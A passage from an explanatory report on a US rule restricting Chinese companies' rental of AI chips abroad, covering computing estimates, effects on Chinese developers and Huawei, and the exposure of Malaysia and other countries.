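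The totals are estimates. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published one in October 2026, and ChinaTalk has published two. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* and the Russian site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* summarize the institute's estimate.

| Estimate | Rented abroad, in H100 equivalents | Share of China's AI computing power |
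|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Not given here | More than a third |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | 1 million | 24 percent |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 1.2 million in large clusters | About a fifth |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 31 percent |

ChinaTalk changed its model between the two estimates, so the lower share does not mean that rentals fell. Rented chips matter more for training than their share suggests, because they sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that a third of the computing power China can use to train the most advanced models is rented. The 1.2 million H100 equivalents come to about 19 billion TPP, or nearly 1,600 times what a data center may provide to restricted companies without a license.

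Three data centers in the Malaysian state of Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne runs two of them and Bridge Data Centres runs the third. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site in Batam, Indonesia. The tenants' identities are partly inferred, and the tracking may miss smaller sites. But if the data are roughly right, a handful of license decisions will determine most of the rule's effect.

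Chinese companies had planned to expand much further. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licenses to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a House of Representatives disclosure on 19 November. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern.

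### What Chinese developers expect to lose

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents computing power for training and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses overseas access entirely. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally follow around January 2027. A person familiar with the company now expects it around the middle of 2027.

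That estimate comes from an anonymous source and assumes a complete loss of access. Moonshot would lose less if some of its providers got licenses or if it kept several small rentals below the threshold. It has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center and is looking for capacity in Europe. Section 744.24 applies there too, so a European provider would need a license for a cluster of the size Moonshot probably wants.

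Another developer, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can explain little of that delay. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one). The source also thought the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

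The rule's effect is hard to isolate because American developers tightened their defenses against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, in the same months. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said those defenses would slow intermediate releases sooner, since developers use distillation mainly in post-training. He expected limits on rented chips to have a major impact on pretraining, the long first stage that builds a flagship model's basic abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the gap between Chinese and Western models at three to six months and suggests that export controls and curbs on distillation could widen it to as much as nine months.

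ChinaTalk has tried to estimate the effect of the rule alone. In its model, each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule stops would add slightly more than a month to the delay in China's frontier computing power by the end of 2028. Its headline figure of a six-month delay therefore corresponds to stopping a little under 60 percent of the rented computing power. ChinaTalk expects a shorter delay in model capabilities, because Chinese developers can copy methods that others have proved.

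The exemption for recommendation systems could account for much of what the rule fails to stop. DayOne earns 69 percent of its revenue from one company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance, which also builds advanced AI models. If BIS accepted that this customer uses most of its chips at DayOne only to rank videos, much of the largest known pool of rented chips could stay available without a license.

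These effects will not show up in the models themselves until well into 2027. Developers will have trained most of the models they release this winter on chips they rented before the rule, so those releases will be poor evidence of its effect.

### Whether Chinese chips can replace the rented ones

Opponents of export controls have long argued that customers who cannot get American chips will buy Chinese ones. That has already happened in China. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two Chinese chipmakers were set to dominate the country's AI server market. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company's share of the Chinese market had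 fallen to zero.

Some of Huawei's growth would have happened even if Washington had allowed more sales. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增*, Chinese regulators privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and a vice premier called those who refused domestic chips traitors.

The main obstacle to replacing rented chips with Chinese ones is volume. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output comes to about 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. At that rate, Huawei would need about 16 months to match the 1.2 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad. It would also have to turn away existing customers, who already want more chips than it can make.

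Half of the 1.5 million are 950PRs, which have slower memory and are better suited to the first stage of answering a query than to training. Huawei's best chip for other work, the 950DT, has about half the H100's arithmetic speed and similar memory bandwidth. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs this year.

Memory is the main bottleneck for Huawei's AI chip production. Huawei has relied on a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory from before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could reach about 1 million H100 equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about Chinese factories, estimating that they could produce several million Huawei processor dies a year. Both estimates could be right, since a finished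 chip needs memory as well as a processor.

Forecasts of Huawei's AI chip production have been too low before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many. The paper's broader conclusion has held up better, because the council calculated that even at that pace Huawei would produce only about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026.

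Huawei doesn't need to match Nvidia's worldwide output to replace what Chinese developers have lost. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but several times the 2.8 million that the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to rent by the end of 2027. On these figures, the rule would hurt Chinese developers most over the next two or three years.

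The quality of Chinese chips limits training models more than running them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips with Huawei engineers on hand, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

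The Remote Access Rule also affects Chinese chips made abroad. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi while they work out the new rules for foundries. If BIS does not license data center chips for ByteDance and Baidu, they will have to compete with Huawei for Chinese factories and memory.

### Malaysia's exposure and its position

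Malaysia has the most at stake of the five designated countries. Data center and cloud projects made up 35.2 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. How much of the industry depends on Chinese customers is unclear:

- The central bank governor said that Chinese companies make up 13 percent of the 120 companies in the industry (The Straits Times' *Malaysia says growth stronger than expected but AI risks loom*).
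- Analysts link 30 to 45 percent of data center capacity to Chinese demand (The Business Times' *Maybank reviews portfolio as chip curbs hit data centres*).
- People in the industry think about half of 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market (The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*).

The governor counted companies regardless of size, and a Malaysian-owned site can have mostly Chinese tenants. The higher figures are therefore closer to what the rule affects, though they include capacity with no advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports that the trade minister told The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, in a written reply that the ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. Many operators are bound by confidentiality agreements, and those that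 only rent out space and power may not know who uses the servers.

The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates the curbs could take 0.19 percentage points off the country's growth in 2027 in the worst case. That case assumes a six-month disruption to data center operations and the postponement of 25 percent of the capacity under construction. Even this loss would be small for Malaysia's economy, which grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter, probably because a data center's most expensive parts are imported chips, and buying fewer of them hardly reduces what Malaysians produce. The losses would fall on particular operators, builders, lenders and towns in Johor.

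Morgan Stanley's analysts are more pessimistic and think the restrictions could take about 0.2 percentage points off growth in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in both 2027 and 2028, according to Mint's *Morgan Stanley Sees Asean Stock Opportunity Despite US Chip Curb* (2026). The bank also cut its forecast of the region's data center capacity by 15 percent. It still expects the slowdown to be temporary, because American companies may take up some of the capacity.

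Few losses have been observed so far. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that the Malaysian arm of the Dubai company Damac forfeited its deposit on a $49 million land deal a day after the rule took effect. Banks are asking data centers who uses the chips they house. YTL Power, which owns a large data center business, lost an eighth of its market value in the week of 10 November, but that was before BIS released the rule, when investors were worried about the company's ties to Megaspeed.

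On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He rejected any condition that would prevent companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

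Neither point matches the text of the Remote Access Rule, which covers advanced chips shipped into Malaysia and computing power rented out from there. It does not bar Chinese companies from building factories or dictate where American factories export. Anwar may have been describing separate demands in the trade talks. The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said of the rule, "We will comply".

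Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States could turn that promise into an obligation. The export control clause in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which the two governments signed in October 2025, commits Malaysia to align with American controls and keep its companies from undermining them. In January 2026 Anwar told parliament that the agreement was not final and enforcement had not begun, according to Free Malaysia Today's *M'sia seeking written assurance from US on trade pact, says Anwar* (2026). The government wanted written assurance that the agreement would not limit its freedom to set policy. If the clause takes effect, Washington could argue that Malaysia must act against data centers that rent to Chinese companies without a license, even though Malaysian law restricts only the export of the chips.

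### Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Singapore's government has mostly argued that outsiders overestimate the country's role in the chip trade. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, according to Head Topics. Wong thought Singapore could manage a fall in transit trade, and was more worried about the supply of chips to local companies and data centers.

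The local effect may be to delay data center construction. In August, four operators provisionally won 50 megawatts each in Singapore's latest allocation of data center capacity. The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’* reports that the brokerage CGS International thinks construction of this capacity could be deferred. One of the four, Digital Realty, said it would have to be more selective about customers and might favor those that can import GPUs more easily. Another, Keppel, did not expect a significant impact.

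In Thailand, analysts expect less demand for data center space from Chinese technology companies. Indonesia has lost the Moonshot deal and Tencent's lease at Batam. Anwar said he had discussed the rule with Wong and hoped to do the same with Indonesia's president, so that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) could adopt a common position, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*. A joint position would help smaller governments in negotiations, but Singapore is asking for trusted access for its own users, while Malaysia also wants to keep its Chinese investors.

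Brazil is outside ASEAN and will have to negotiate alone. The growth forecasts from CIMB and Morgan Stanley do not cover it, and neither does the halt in shipments that Nvidia reportedly ordered for the other four countries. Brazilian companies face the same license requirement, but judging by the locations of the sites Epoch AI tracks, Brazil has a much smaller rental business with Chinese customers to lose.

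### Nvidia, its sellers and American cloud companies

Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* describes a CNBC report that chip sellers are refusing to supply cloud companies that rent any computing power to Chinese customers.

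A cloud company with ten Chinese-rented GPUs and no linked sites is far below the threshold, but a seller still has reason to refuse it. The seller would have to collect and keep evidence about every such customer, and it risks a penalty if the customer turns out to rent more. Nvidia had previously capped its cloud partners' Chinese business at 49 percent, just under the 50 percent that BIS now says its 2023 rule implied. The new policy suggests that sellers consider small Chinese rentals not worth the trouble, which makes the control stricter in practice than on paper.

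The sellers now have thousands of B300 processors meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. Rental prices for the B300 fell by about 7 percent in a month, one of the few measured effects, but the Megaspeed scandal and ordinary competition may account for part of the drop.

The revenue at stake is harder to measure. The Institute for Progress expected Chinese rentals abroad to grow by the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s during 2027, or about 530,000 B300s measured by TPP. At the $40,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumes, those B300s would cost about $21 billion. They would equal 9 percent of the number of chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make this year. The actual loss should be lower, because BIS may license some rentals and other customers will buy many of the chips. The modest fall in rental prices suggests that demand from other customers is strong.

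Huang has repeatedly argued that letting Nvidia sell more chips in China would benefit the United States, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Nvidia has also warned customers that the Remote Access Security Act could give Washington broader control over cloud services. Huang's own situation complicates Nvidia's case. He resigned on 12 November over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive and returned 11 days later with President Trump's support, which led ChinaTalk to doubt whether the Commerce Department would enforce the rule.

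American cloud companies gain the most, since they can still equip sites in the five countries without a license. Malaysian data centers had contracted 8.4 gigawatts of power by June, about 30 percent of which CGS links to companies headquartered in the United States. Kenanga Investment Bank expects demand in Malaysia to shift further toward American companies and operators without Chinese customers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*.

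Local operators are looking for American customers too. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70 percent of its customers by mid-2027. Some operators may have to cut prices to attract them. American AI developers short of electricity at home could then get a discount on renting the chips that Chinese developers had been using. But American providers also lose business, as Oracle did with Tencent.

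### Buying time or building up Huawei

Supporters think the controls give American developers and the US government time. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, argues that closing loopholes and stopping distillation could together secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this lead could also help in talks with China about AI safety. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), controls rarely stop any particular training run but burden China's whole AI industry, which also needs chips for experiments and for serving users.

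Chinese developers' own accounts of a shortage support this case. Moonshot expects longer gaps between releases, and DeepSeek's founder told investors that limited production would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips until 2028. The main evidence against it comes from the Institute for Progress, which itself wants tighter controls. It estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet leading Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. If a 16-fold advantage produces such a small lead, removing a quarter of China's computing power may not widen it much. Anthropic says distillation has kept the gap small, a claim that will be easier to test if its defenses against distillation hold.

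Critics reply that the controls will strengthen Huawei. So far, the evidence for this is better on revenue and software than on output. Huawei already sells every chip it can make, so new customers mainly raise its prices, and the price of the 950PR reportedly rose by about 20 percent. But higher prices help pay for new factories, and developers who have no alternative help Huawei find and fix faults in its software. Epoch AI thinks this feedback could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, though it also finds that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. Huawei had announced before the Remote Access Rule that it was bringing forward its next training chip, the 960DT, by nine months to early 2027.

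The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested in May that leaving cloud access open was useful to Washington because it let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, kept them paying for American technology and preserved the option of cutting them off later. Washington probably saw little in Johor, where foreign companies run the main sites and even the Malaysian government did not know who the customers were. It did have the option of cutting Chinese companies off, but has now used most of it.

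It could also backfire if idle chips end up in China. Some people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that small companies with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to smuggle their chips there than to find new tenants, Mint reports. Chinese developers would be better off with smuggled chips than with no access to chips in Johor, and American officials could no longer cut off their access. BIS is adding export control officers in Malaysia and Thailand, who could count the chips at the main sites before the February deadline to set a baseline.
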